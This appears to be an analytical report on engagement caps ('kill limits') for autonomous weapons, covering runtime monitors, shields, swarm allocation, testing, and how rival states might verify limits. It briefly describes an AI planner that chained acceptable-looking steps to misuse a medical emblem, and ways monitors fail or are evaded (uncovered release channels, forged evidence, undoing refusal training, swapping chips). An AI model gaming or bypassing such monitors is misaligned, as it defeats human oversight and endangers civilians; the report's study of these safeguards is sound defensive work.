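A kill limit reduces the total number of attacks, while better accuracy reduces the share that are wrong. If 10 per cent of 1,000 attacks are wrong, halving the error rate leaves 50 wrongful attacks and 950 correct ones. Halving the number of attacks also leaves 50 wrongful attacks, but only 450 correct ones. An army that can reliably improve accuracy should therefore do so.

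Supporters of this approach can point out that human approval doesn't guarantee accuracy. CNA (2018), a US research organisation separate from CNAS, notes that friendly fire caused 17 per cent of American casualties during major combat in Iraq in 2003. It concludes that requiring a human for each "trigger-pull" decision will not remove the risk to civilians. It found that the international force in Afghanistan had more success from 2009, when it moved some important checks to before operators were under pressure. An army could similarly check the area thoroughly before launching an autonomous weapon.

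Accuracy is a less dependable safeguard when nobody knows the true error rate. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that AI may reduce human error while introducing new kinds of mistake that experience with human operators may not help testers predict. Scharre recalls that NASA managers estimated the chance of losing a space shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a higher rate than even the engineers expected.

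Very low error rates can still produce many accidents. Scharre considers a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a friendly aircraft at each encounter. A million encounters would produce about 100 such attacks. A cap would limit how many happened before someone had to investigate.

The two approaches work best together. An army could start a new weapon with a low cap and raise it as people checked more attacks and found few mistakes. It should lower the cap again after a software update or a move to unfamiliar terrain, because the earlier results might no longer apply. The cap would then block useful attacks most often when the army knew least about the weapon, which is also when a hidden fault is most likely.

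### Where limits make sense

The case for a kill limit is strongest for a reusable drone that can attack several vehicles without human approval. A fault could cause many wrongful attacks in a single flight, and pausing the drone would not usually leave its own side defenceless. A low cap on engagements, followed by a real check of the results, would suit such a drone. If jamming makes the check impossible in flight, the drone can return to base for it, though it would miss some targets as a result.

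For large numbers of single-use drones, a useful kill limit covers the whole mission or fleet, because the main danger is a fault the drones share. Decoys are a smaller problem for these drones than for air defence, provided that people use the pause at the limit to check what the first drones hit.

Guns and missiles that defend ships or bases against incoming missiles are the hardest case for supporters of limits. The argument about faults still applies, as the Patriot shootings showed, but if the weapon stopped firing at the wrong moment, everyone it was protecting could be killed. A high overall cap, renewed well before it is reached, is about the strictest limit a military could safely accept. Trained operators who can override the system, and who are willing to doubt it, probably matter more than the size of the cap.

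## Enforcing a limit inside the weapon

A drone that carries several munitions needs something to count its attacks and stop it at a limit. Engineers could try to train the drone's model to stop at the limit, but penalising forbidden attacks during training only makes them less likely, and nobody can find a limit of three attacks by reading millions of weights. Trained behaviour is also easy to remove. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how states could reassure each other about AI, notes that anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests.

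The usual alternative is a runtime monitor, a small separate program or circuit that checks each action the model proposes and blocks forbidden ones. Only the monitor can operate the release mechanism. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating a learned system's capability from its authority. Retraining the model leaves the monitor unchanged. The monitor is also much easier to test than the model, because a counter that starts at three has only four possible values, while the model's camera can produce a practically unlimited number of images.

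### One decision, step by step

Suppose a drone carries four munitions. Before launch, an officer sets a cap of three engagements, a box on the map, a two-hour time limit and a list of permitted targets containing only tanks and artillery. The model finds what it classifies as a tank and proposes an attack. The monitor then goes through these steps:

1. Check that the drone and the target are both inside the box.
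2. Check that the munition would land before the two hours are up.
3. Check that "tank" is on the list of permitted targets.
4. Check that at least one engagement remains.
5. Reserve one engagement by changing the count from three to two, in memory that survives a loss of power.
6. Release the munition.
7. Record the time, position, picture, category and new count.
8. If the count has reached zero, block further attacks and either send the drone home or ask for re-authorisation.

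If any of the first four checks fails, or the monitor lacks the information to make it, the munition stays on the drone.

The monitor reserves the engagement before the release because the power could fail between the two steps. If it counted afterwards, the drone could make one attack, lose power, and restart with three engagements still left, allowing four attacks in total. When the monitor reserves first, the same failure wastes at most one engagement.

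The record lets the officer see what the first three attacks hit before allowing more. In *ICRAC Working Paper #2* (2018), the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on military robots, proposed tamper-proof records of every engagement. The committee wanted an outside body to be able to check afterwards whether a human had controlled a particular attack.

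American policy already calls for something like the first two checks. Scharre (2023) notes that the Pentagon's revised directive on autonomy added a geographic limit to the older time limit and left room for other constraints. Those constraints could include an engagement cap.

### The ethical governor

In 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and two colleagues described a monitor for armed robots, which they called an "ethical governor" after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) says researchers generally regard the governor as the first working program to reason explicitly about ethics.

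The governor held two sets of rules. Prohibitions came from the laws of war and the mission's orders, and obligations specified the targets the robot had been told to attack. An attack could go ahead only if it broke no prohibition and met at least one obligation. The governor then compared the expected damage to civilians with the target's military importance, using a table with five levels of importance and four levels of damage.

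Arkin's team demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone whose control software proposed attacking every enemy it identified. In one scene, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside its permitted area. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a protected cultural site. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a combination of weapon and release point that would damage neither building, so it allowed the attack, although the bomb might have killed the people in the taxi.

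The demonstration showed that software could apply such rules, but it used prepared scenes and invented weapon data. The researchers also assumed that the drone could identify its targets accurately. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that identification is the hardest part, especially in wars where fighters wear no uniform. If a line of buses is labeled "enemy convoy", the governor will apply its rules for enemy convoys to the buses.

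The governor also had no equivalent of a kill limit. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) notes that designs of this kind judge single actions or short plans, and proposes keeping a running total of how far a system has departed from acceptable behaviour. Without such a total, the governor could have approved attacks on ten convoys in a row, each with its own taxi. A harm budget would have added up the risk to all ten taxis.

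### Runtime assurance in aviation

Aircraft engineers developed a similar design to prevent crashes. In the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha, an advanced controller flies the aircraft until the aircraft nears the limits of safe operation. A decision module then switches to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), methods for verifying a new kind of controller have historically arrived years or decades after the controller itself. Runtime assurance lets engineers use the new controller sooner because they only have to verify the simpler controller and the decision module.

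A weapon's monitor can be simpler than an aircraft's because the backup for most attacks is to do nothing, whereas an aircraft's backup has to be able to fly it.

The best evidence that runtime assurance works comes from Auto GCAS, which takes control of a fighter and pulls it up when it is about to hit the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it made about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours of flight tests. The US Air Force began using it in 2014, and its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, says in *Auto GCAS* that it has saved 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop it, says in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that it can prevent 98 per cent of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground.

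A newer system enforces limits more like those on a weapon. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of software called Guardrails on the X-62A, the modified F-16 used for the AI dogfights. The software continually calculates whether the jet could still stay within its limits by making a level 180-degree turn. The pilot has full control when the jet is far from a limit. As the jet gets closer, the software mixes more of that turn into the pilot's commands.

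In September 2024 a human pilot flew five flights and deliberately tried to break the limits. In one test the jet had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and in others inside an invisible boundary, or geofence. Guardrails passed all 14 tests, keeping the jet within the limits each time. It sometimes intervened too early, well before the jet reached the minimum altitude. The tests did not include an AI pilot, which might push against the limits in ways a human would not think of.

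Guardrails never commanded more than the permitted 4 g, a measure of the force on the pilot, but the aircraft briefly exceeded that limit by a fraction of a g because the software's simplified model did not capture exactly how the jet would respond. A kill limit has a similar gap between command and result, because a monitor can cap the exact number of weapon releases but cannot control what each explosion does.

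### Shielding and current work

Researchers in reinforcement learning call a runtime monitor a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two versions. One gives the software a list of safe actions to choose from, and the other replaces the software's chosen action only if it is unsafe. A shield can work during training as well as afterwards, so the software never has to make the forbidden mistake to learn from it.

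A shield has to act before a violation becomes unavoidable. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. Their method treats the problem as a game against the environment and blocks any action after which the environment could force a violation. An attack counter requires little planning ahead, since the monitor can block a fourth attack at the last moment. The area check requires more, because a munition released just inside the box could drift out of it.

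The researchers tested shields in four simulations: a robot on a grid, a car, a submarine video game and a water tank. The shielded software broke no rules. Without a shield, the car was still hitting walls at the end of its training. On one grid, the shielded software reached the top score, but software trained with large penalties instead of a shield never did.

The shield's guarantee depends on its model of the environment. If the real car brakes more slowly than the modeled one, the shield may act too late.

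*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou et al., 2026) applies the idea to military staff work, using a monitor to supervise a language model that arranges medical evacuations. In one example, the model gets a helicopter protected medical status, plans a route across the front line, adds ammunition to the cargo notes and then sends the helicopter across. Each step looks acceptable by itself, but together they misuse the medical emblem. The monitor catches this because it keeps a record of earlier steps, just as a monitor enforcing an engagement cap has to keep a record of earlier attacks.

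In simulation, a planner that did not know the rules broke them in most missions without the monitor and in none with it. After a refusal, four out of five cases still ended acceptably. The researchers also found that the protection fails if the software can act through a channel the monitor does not cover, or if someone can forge the evidence the monitor uses. The system does not control weapons, but the finding about uncovered channels applies directly to them, because even a perfect counter cannot enforce a limit if the model has a second way to release a munition.

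### What a monitor can guarantee

A monitor can count releases exactly if every release has to go through it and its count survives a restart. It can enforce a time limit if its clock works, and an area limit if it has accurate data on where the drone is and where the munition will land. None of these checks depends on the recognition model identifying the target correctly.

The check on target type depends on the model's classification of the target. If the model labels an ambulance "tank", the monitor finds "tank" on the list and permits the attack. It would count the attack as the second of three allowed, but would not detect that it was unlawful. A monitor enforcing a harm budget also depends on its casualty estimates.

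Designers could give the monitor its own sensor. In the earlier example of an area with 20 military vehicles and 980 civilian objects, the detector flagged 18 of the vehicles and about 20 of the other objects. Suppose a separate heat sensor confirms 90 per cent of the real vehicles and wrongly confirms 10 per cent of the other objects. If the two systems' mistakes are unrelated, about 16 vehicles and two other objects pass both checks, and precision rises from 48 to 89 per cent. But if everything that fools the camera also fools the heat sensor, all 20 other objects pass, and precision falls slightly to 45 per cent.

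A second sensor also makes the monitor harder to verify, especially if it needs its own trained model. The simplest arrangement is probably to keep the counter separate from the second sensor, so a mistake about targets cannot affect the count.

### Sharing 20 engagements among ten drones

A swarm of ten drones might have a mission limit of 20 engagements. The officer could divide the limit before launch, as with the eight loitering munitions, and give each drone two. If the enemy shoots down three drones before they attack, the other seven can make only 14 attacks. A drone that finds five targets also has to stop after two, even if another drone has found none.

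Alternatively, the drones could draw on a shared pool of engagements. One computer keeps the count, and each drone must request an engagement from it before attacking. The computer reduces the count before it replies, so a lost message may waste an engagement but can never create an extra one. The seven surviving drones could then use all 20, provided each carried at least three munitions. If each carried two, they could still make only 14 attacks, no more than without the pool.

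The pool stops working when jamming cuts the link. If each drone continued with its last known count, ten isolated drones with a count of 20 remaining engagements could make up to 200 attacks between them, if they had enough munitions. To keep the limit, a drone that cannot reach the pool must hold its fire.

A compromise is to give each drone one engagement in advance and keep ten in the pool. The table shows how many attacks the swarm could make under each method if every drone carries three munitions and any drone that is lost has not yet attacked.

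| Method | No losses, link works | Three drones lost, link works | Three drones lost, no link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two each | 20 | 14 | 14 |
| Shared pool | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| One each, ten shared | 20 | 17 | 7 |

The swarm could try to recover the engagements of lost drones, but a silent drone may be jammed rather than lost. If the pool took back six engagements from three silent drones that were still flying, the swarm could make 26 attacks. Giving each drone's allowance an expiry time would prevent this, as long as all the clocks agreed. After that time, the silent drone could no longer attack, and the others could safely use its share.

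The best method depends on how heavily the enemy jams. Where jamming is heavy, as along much of the front in Ukraine, only dividing the limit in advance keeps most of the swarm useful. The wasted engagements are acceptable because the officer can launch more drones after checking what the first ones hit.

### Software, locked hardware and munitions carried

An army can enforce a limit in software, in hardware that crews cannot reprogram, or by loading fewer munitions.

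| | Software | Locked hardware | Munitions carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to change the limit | Install an update | Replace a part | Load more or fewer |
| Still works if the main software fails | Only if it runs separately | Yes | Yes |
| Can check area and target type | Yes | Only in simple forms | No |
| Can allow more attacks in flight | Yes | Only if designed to | No |

A limit set in software is the easiest to change, which also makes it easier to remove, deliberately or by mistake. A limit built into hardware is more dependable, but a design error is much harder to fix after the weapon has left the factory.

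Weapons already contain locked safety hardware. A fuze, the device that sets off a warhead, also keeps it from exploding until it is a safe distance from the people who launched it. The US fuze safety standard, as reproduced by emilspec, requires manufacturers to embed any electronic safety logic permanently in the device. *Electronic Fuzes Advance Modern Weapon Systems*, a paper from the manufacturer Northrop Grumman, says the standards forbid alterable memory and that nobody can reprogram the code in the company's fuzes.

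Changes in the chip market have made the rule harder to follow. According to a 2011 presentation published by NDIA, an American defence industry association, safety boards had so far approved only chips that engineers can write once, while manufacturers were rapidly replacing these with rewritable ones. Engineers have since worked out ways to use some rewritable chips safely in fuzes.

Armed forces accept fuzes with safety logic that their own crews cannot change. That logic protects the people firing the weapon. Armies have less reason to want a kill limit locked, because the limit often protects people on the other side.

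A kill limit also needs a count that changes during the mission. Write-once memory can provide one if the weapon permanently uses up one bit for each engagement, so that restarting the weapon cannot reset the count. To renew the limit, the crew would have to fit a new part, which would suit a drone that returns to base between flights.

The three methods can back each other up. A drone might carry six munitions, with a hardware ceiling of four engagements and a software cap of three for a particular mission. If the software failed, the hardware would stop the drone after four engagements, one over the cap instead of three.

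Patell and Guest cite an estimate that hardware able to enforce limits on what powerful AI systems can do may take several years to develop. A counter on a drone is far easier to build, because it can work without any analysis of what the model is doing.

### How enforcement fails

Miscounting is the most basic failure. A restart may reset the counter, or one command may release two munitions. Identical monitors would all share such a bug. Nuclear plants face the same problem with their safety software, and *GURU* reports that the established defence is to use different designs. A drone could have two monitors written by separate teams, both of which must approve each attack. If each wrongly blocked 1 per cent of attacks, the pair would wrongly block about 2 per cent, which seems a minor drawback unless the weapon is defending people.

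Position signals are less dependable than counters. Even Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital map of the terrain, according to AFRL, and both sides in Ukraine jam satellite navigation. A monitor that loses its position signal can block all attacks or estimate its position from its speed and direction. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers almost 17 kilometres in ten minutes, so a 5 per cent error would put its estimated position off by more than 800 metres. The monitor could allow for this by shrinking the permitted box as the uncertainty grew. Jamming does not affect the count, which is a good reason to have an engagement cap as well as an area limit.

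An update can make the monitor permit the wrong targets even if the model and the monitor each work properly. Suppose the model reports categories as numbers, and the monitor permits category 3, which means "tank". If an update inserts a new category and 3 now means "lorry", the monitor will permit attacks on lorries. Testing the model alone would not reveal the problem. The Pentagon's directive requires a weapon to be retested after changes to how it operates, including changes caused by machine learning, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Those tests would need to cover the model and the monitor together.

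The hardest failure to prevent is the owner removing the limit. The Department of Defense directive calls for anti-tamper protection against "unauthorized parties", but an army that owns a weapon can authorise its own changes. Arkin's team required two people to approve any change to the rules that the governor takes from the laws of war. This helps against a junior officer acting alone, but does little against a high command that can order both people to agree. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype adviser that the team also built to make responsibility for an attack clear, and examines what could follow if operators overrode the system.

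Someone outside the army could hold one of the keys. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an independent registry for AI systems, with legal rules that software checks before each action and a way to revoke a system's authority. Its definition of an AI agent includes autonomous weapons. But few governments would let an outsider disable their weapons during a war, and a jammed drone would not receive the order revoking its authority. The limit may therefore still depend on the owner's promise to keep it, which is more credible if other states can check that the monitor is still installed.

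## Testing a limit and proving it to other states

An army that installs a runtime monitor can check whether it works by reading the code and running as many tests as its budget allows. A rival state usually sees only the outside of the weapon and has to decide from that whether to believe the monitor is there.

### Proving that a counter is correct

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. The proof covers every possible sequence of events, not only the cases that somebody tested.

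For a monitor with an engagement cap of three, the specification might be that the weapon never makes more than three releases on one authorisation. Let r be the number of engagements remaining and u the number the monitor has reserved. The proof then runs as follows:

1. At launch, r is 3 and u is 0, so r + u = 3.
2. Each time the monitor reserves an engagement, r falls by one and u rises by one, so the sum is still 3. The monitor does this only if r is at least 1, so r never drops below zero.
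3. Nothing else in the program changes r or u, so u can never exceed 3. Every release needs its own reservation, so the weapon can never make a fourth.

If a programmer had put the release before the reservation, the proof would fail at the last step, because a release could then happen without a reservation.

Engineers can verify much larger programs than this. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, name seL4 as a promising example of the open designs that rival states might come to trust. They add that physical defences, such as tamper-proof casings, are much less suited to formal proof than software.

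The proof also depends on assumptions about the hardware. It fails if the memory loses the count or if a second wire reaches the release mechanism. No proof can establish that three was a sensible limit.

A trained classifier is poorly suited to formal verification because nobody can write its specification. Engineers would have to define mathematically every image that shows a tank, and they train a model because they cannot do that. Researchers can prove narrower facts, for example that changing each pixel of one picture of a tank by a tiny amount will not change its label, but such a proof does not cover the same tank under a net.

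### How many trials are enough

Testers have to count failures for anything they cannot prove. If a weapon fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n trials without a failure, testers usually rule out any value of p that would make that result less than 5 per cent likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p close to 3 ÷ n.

At 95 per cent confidence, 300 trials without a failure show that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, and 3,000 show that it is below about 0.1 per cent. If one trial fails, testers need about 470 trials in total to support the 1 per cent figure. Even 0.1 per cent may be too high for a large force. At that rate, an army that made as many strikes as Ukraine counted in October 2026 would have about 257 failures in a month.

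A counter is quick to test. On a workbench, with no munitions attached, a machine could attempt a forbidden fourth release every four seconds and finish 3,000 trials in three hours and 20 minutes. Testing target recognition takes far longer because each trial needs a new scene. Flying a drone past the same tank 300 times would teach testers a lot about that tank but little about how the system recognizes other targets.

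The arithmetic also holds only if the trials resemble real use. Suppose a weapon fails in 0.1 per cent of attacks in dry weather and 5 per cent in snow. If all 300 trials take place in summer, the weapon has a 74 per cent chance of a perfect record, but it will still fail in one attack out of 20 in snow. An enemy will look for conditions that the testers left out.

Any update to the model may invalidate the old trials, so a team that retrains its model each month may need to run thousands of new trials each month. But the old evidence about the counter remains valid as long as nobody has changed the monitor.

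The Pentagon's independent test office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), says in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible". The office wants testers to simulate the scenarios they can't test live, and to keep comparing the simulations' predictions with physical tests.

It also recommends using statistics to design the experiments. Five conditions with two settings each, such as day or night and snow or no snow, make 32 combinations, but testing 16 well-chosen ones can be enough to estimate the effect of each condition and each pair of conditions. The smaller set can miss a fault that appears only when three or more conditions occur together.

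### Legal review of new weapons

Lawyers use the results of such tests to decide whether an army may use the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

Reviewers typically ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target. The answer to the last question changes little from place to place for a rifle, but for an autonomous weapon it depends on the error rate in the area where the weapon will search. Reviewers therefore need test data from similar areas.

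Such data is expensive. Boulanin's *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* argues that the technical and financial demands give states a strong incentive to share information about reviews. States will probably share test methods more readily than results, because results could show an enemy how to fool the weapon.

A review could make a kill limit a condition of approval. Lawyers might approve a drone only for attacks on vehicles, in areas that civilians have left, with a cap of three engagements. Removing the cap would then require a new review. But each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the outcome, so the strength of the condition depends on how much influence the lawyers have within their own ministry.

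### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

American weapons also go through operational testing, in which ordinary troops use a weapon in conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to oversee these tests after scandals that included malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam, according to a letter from two members of Congress (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). POGO, an American watchdog group, notes that the law requires the office to test whether weapons are ready for combat before mass production. In December 2024, DOT&E issued *DoD Manual 5000.101* (Department of Defense, 2024), which sets procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

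Five months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), he said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to deliver weapons quickly.

Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the effects a year later. Their report, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. The civilian posts in a GAO table total 89 before the order, 30 just after it and 45 in January 2026. The letter from Congress also cites GAO but gives a starting total of 126, so the two totals probably count different posts.

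The office oversaw 265 programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes than before, or programmes in unfamiliar fields. They said this raised the risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. They also had trouble getting test data for about two months because work had stopped on a support contract.

Autonomous drones suit the Pentagon's fast-track programmes because commanders want them quickly. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 such programmes, according to the letter published by Senator Warren's office. Staff worried that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid some tests. Congress has since required the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties, and the letter argues that the Pentagon is not complying.

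In the summer of 2026 the Pentagon withdrew the office's annual reports from public view. The official reason was that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). On 17 August POGO found that the reports were still on the website but not linked. Two weeks later Defense News reported that readers needed a Defense Department identity card to read them.

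The official reason has some merit, since an enemy who read that a drone mistook inflatable tanks for real ones would know which decoys to buy. But Congress has used these reports to decide which weapons to fund, and a foreign government could have used them to judge whether an American limit worked in tests.

### Why a rival can't simply look

Even a published test report describes only the weapons tested. Two drones of the same model look identical, yet one may stop after three attacks while the other continues until it runs out of munitions, and the only difference between them may be one number in an update. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) makes the same point about autonomy itself, which might be "just a setting" on a drone that a human normally controls.

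Inspectors could ask to read the software, but Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects armed forces to reject this as much too intrusive. The target profiles would show an enemy how to disguise its vehicles, and other parts of the code might show how to jam the drone. Even if the owner agreed and the inspectors found the cap in place, the owner could load a version without it as soon as they left.

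Nuclear inspectors had an easier problem than inspectors of autonomous weapons would. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that such checks depend on physical measurements that experts on both sides can repeat, and that AI has no equivalent. A state could also remove an autonomous weapon's kill limit after an inspection by sending it new software, while the Soviet Union could not have turned one missile into the other that way.

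Watching factories would not help much either. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably spot hidden data centres that use more than ten megawatts, enough for about 10,000 advanced AI chips, but that detection becomes intractable as the amount of computing that matters shrinks. A small drone needs only one modest chip. Kallenborn notes that hobbyists have built paintball turrets that aim and fire by themselves.

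### Records that inspectors open later

If nobody can show in advance how a weapon will behave, inspectors can still check what it did. This is the purpose of the tamper-proof records that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control proposed. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, describe how the records would work under a treaty that requires a human to order every attack:

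1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. It also records who the operator and the commander were.
2. A sealed "glass box", so called because its design is public, computes a hash of the record. A hash is a short code that comes out differently if anyone changes even one bit of the record. The box stores the hash with the time.
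3. The station sends the code to another glass box on the weapon, which detects the shot and notes its time. The order must come before the shot.
4. Inspectors from an international body collect the codes at intervals. The codes would not help a spy, because nobody can work back from a hash to the record.
5. Once the attack no longer matters to the fighting, the inspectors ask for the full record, compute its hash again and compare the two.

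A match proves that nobody has altered the record since the attack. The code in the weapon's box also shows that the weapon was in contact with the station.

To verify a kill limit, the scheme would have to be changed so that the weapon's glass box logs each authorisation and each attack that followed it. Inspectors would then check that no authorisation led to more than three attacks. This would suit a reusable drone, because its box returns with it. For a weapon that destroys itself, Altmann suggests sending the data to the control station just before the attack. A munition without a radio link can't do that, but its launcher could log how many munitions it released under each order, which would give the maximum number of attacks they could have made.

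All this assumes that every weapon has a glass box and that no attack bypasses it. A hash also cannot show whether someone staged the scene before the box sealed the record.

Random checks would catch widespread forgery but not rare forgery. At the October rate, Ukraine would make about 3 million strikes a year. If 1 per cent of the strike records were false, inspectors who opened 300 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one. If only 300 of the 3 million were false, that chance would fall to about 3 per cent.

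Inspectors would therefore also need to follow up suspicious events. Altmann suggests looking for reactions too fast for a human, or for swarms that split into more groups than operators could plausibly control. Those signs point to autonomy but provide little evidence about a cap. An observer who saw a drone make a fourth attack would still need to know whether anyone had renewed its authorisation.

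Wreckage can provide further evidence. Kallenborn argues that a drone with no way to receive commands probably chose its own target, and that one without a specialised AI chip probably did not. Ukrainian examiners used the lack of a command link as evidence at Zaporizhzhia, where the drones had no antennas. A wreck without a monitor would prove that at least one drone had no working limit, but finding a monitor would reveal little about the other drones. Military drones may also be designed to encrypt their data or destroy themselves to hinder examination.

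Parts of the scheme already exist. Armed forces routinely record remotely controlled attacks, and ordinary software computes hashes. Altmann considers the extra cost negligible compared with the cost of developing the weapons. That is probably true of a large armed drone, but less so of a quadcopter costing a few hundred dollars. Altmann says the complete scheme still needs development and testing, including a systematic study of how states might cheat.

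### Attestation

Attestation is cryptographic evidence of which software a device is running. In a typical design, the manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip. When the drone starts, the chip computes a hash of the software the drone loads. An inspector sends the chip a random number, and the chip uses its key to sign the number and the hash together. The random number stops the owner from replaying an old answer. The inspector then compares the hash with the hash of the version both sides agreed on.

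A kill limit is better suited to attestation than most AI rules, because only the monitor has to be open to inspection. Two governments could read its few hundred lines of code, check the formal proof and agree on the hash, while keeping the recognition software secret.

The result would prove that a particular chip was running the agreed monitor at that moment, but not that the monitor controlled the munitions. A state could cheat by leaving the approved chip on board to pass the test and connecting the release mechanism to a different one. Inspectors would have to trace the wiring, which might reveal secrets. *AI Verification*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, examines how to check whether a machine such as a military drone contains an AI and which functions the AI could command. It found that researchers had proposed few practical ways to do so.

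The technology is further along in data centres. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that some of the necessary security features are already common in AI chips, because they also protect against hackers. But they warn that using these features between rival states raises unsolved technical problems, such as suppliers that one side does not trust. Inspectors can also return to a data centre, whereas a drone's owner can replace its chip on the way to the front.

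### Chips that enforce agreed rules

A state can stop giving attestations at any time. Aarne and Petrie describe a stronger arrangement that uses a separate processor, placed beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case, to block any work that breaks agreed rules. They designed it mainly for data centres. In a weapon, it could enforce a cap even after relations between the two states had broken down.

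They call the idea of using it in military systems "still quite speculative" and list several open questions. One is how to turn an arms control promise into a rule that a chip can check. An engagement cap is about as easy to turn into such a rule as any promise could be, since the chip only has to count. It is much harder to stop an army from swapping the chip for an unrestricted one when war begins, or to show a rival that the chip controls the weapon without revealing how the rest of the weapon works.

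Each side would also have to trust the factory that makes the devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors take apart one in every 1,000 finished devices, chosen at random. If someone had slipped in 1,000 doctored devices, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one. Alternatively, each side could supply its own processor, and the device would shut down if their outputs differed. This may be acceptable in a data centre, but it would let a rival's component disable a weapon in the middle of a battle.

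Some components exist, including openly published designs for security chips, but nobody has shown the complete system working in a weapon.

### Weapons that can only defend

A state might instead build weapons that cannot attack. In the 1980s the American engineer Eric Drexler used the term "active shield" for a defensive system with built-in constraints that limit or prevent offensive use. Patell and Guest include active shields among their speculative options for reassuring rivals. They use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that makes an action very difficult or impossible. Such a step is more convincing than a promise not to take the action.

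A simple example would be an anti-aircraft gun fixed to a concrete base, with a steel block that keeps the barrel from pointing lower than ten degrees above the horizon. A visiting inspector could see that the gun could not fire at people in the street or advance with an army. These limits would hold until somebody cut out the block or moved the gun.

The block would also weaken the defence. At a distance of 1,000 metres, the gun could not hit anything flying below about 176 metres, and attackers would soon learn to fly lower. Short-range guns on fixed mounts have long existed, but no state seems to have built one with this kind of limit for a rival to inspect.

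Most defensive weapons also have offensive uses. Russia has fired S-300 missiles, designed to shoot down aircraft, at ground targets in Ukraine. A good air defence can also protect an aggressor's troops as they advance. Gubrud and Altmann accept an exemption for defensive systems only if the weapon protects a place or vehicle with people in it, humans supervise it, and it waits for a human decision for as long as safety allows.

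### Limits that are visible from outside

The easiest limits to verify are those on things an inspector can see, weigh or count. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) suggest regulating the size, weight or payload of AI-enabled weapons as an alternative to intrusive inspections.

| Limit | What a rival could check | What it restricts | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions carried | Racks and bomb bays | Attacks per flight | Reload, or add racks |
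| Range | Fuel tank or battery, and test flights | How far away a weapon can attack | Launch from closer |
| Numbers deployed | Weapons at declared bases | Size of a single wave | Hide some weapons |
| Engagement cap in software | Very little | Attacks per authorisation | Install an update |

Under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness, states exchange photographs of their main conventional weapon types and, for tanks, the gun calibre and unladen weight. Altmann would extend such exchanges to uncrewed weapons.

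Suppose a state has 100 armed drones, each with ten munition racks, and promises that a software cap will stop each drone after three attacks. If the promise is true, one wave can make at most 300 attacks without new authorisation. A cautious rival will still prepare for 1,000, because it can see the racks but not the software. Removing seven racks from each drone would make the promise believable, but the drones would then have to return for more munitions after three attacks, even when a human was ready to authorise more in flight.

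Visible limits work best for large weapons such as aircraft and ships. Small quadcopters fit in a van, and Kallenborn notes that Russia and Ukraine have each built more than a million drones. Inspectors could not count them all, and a workshop could add another munition rack to one in an afternoon.

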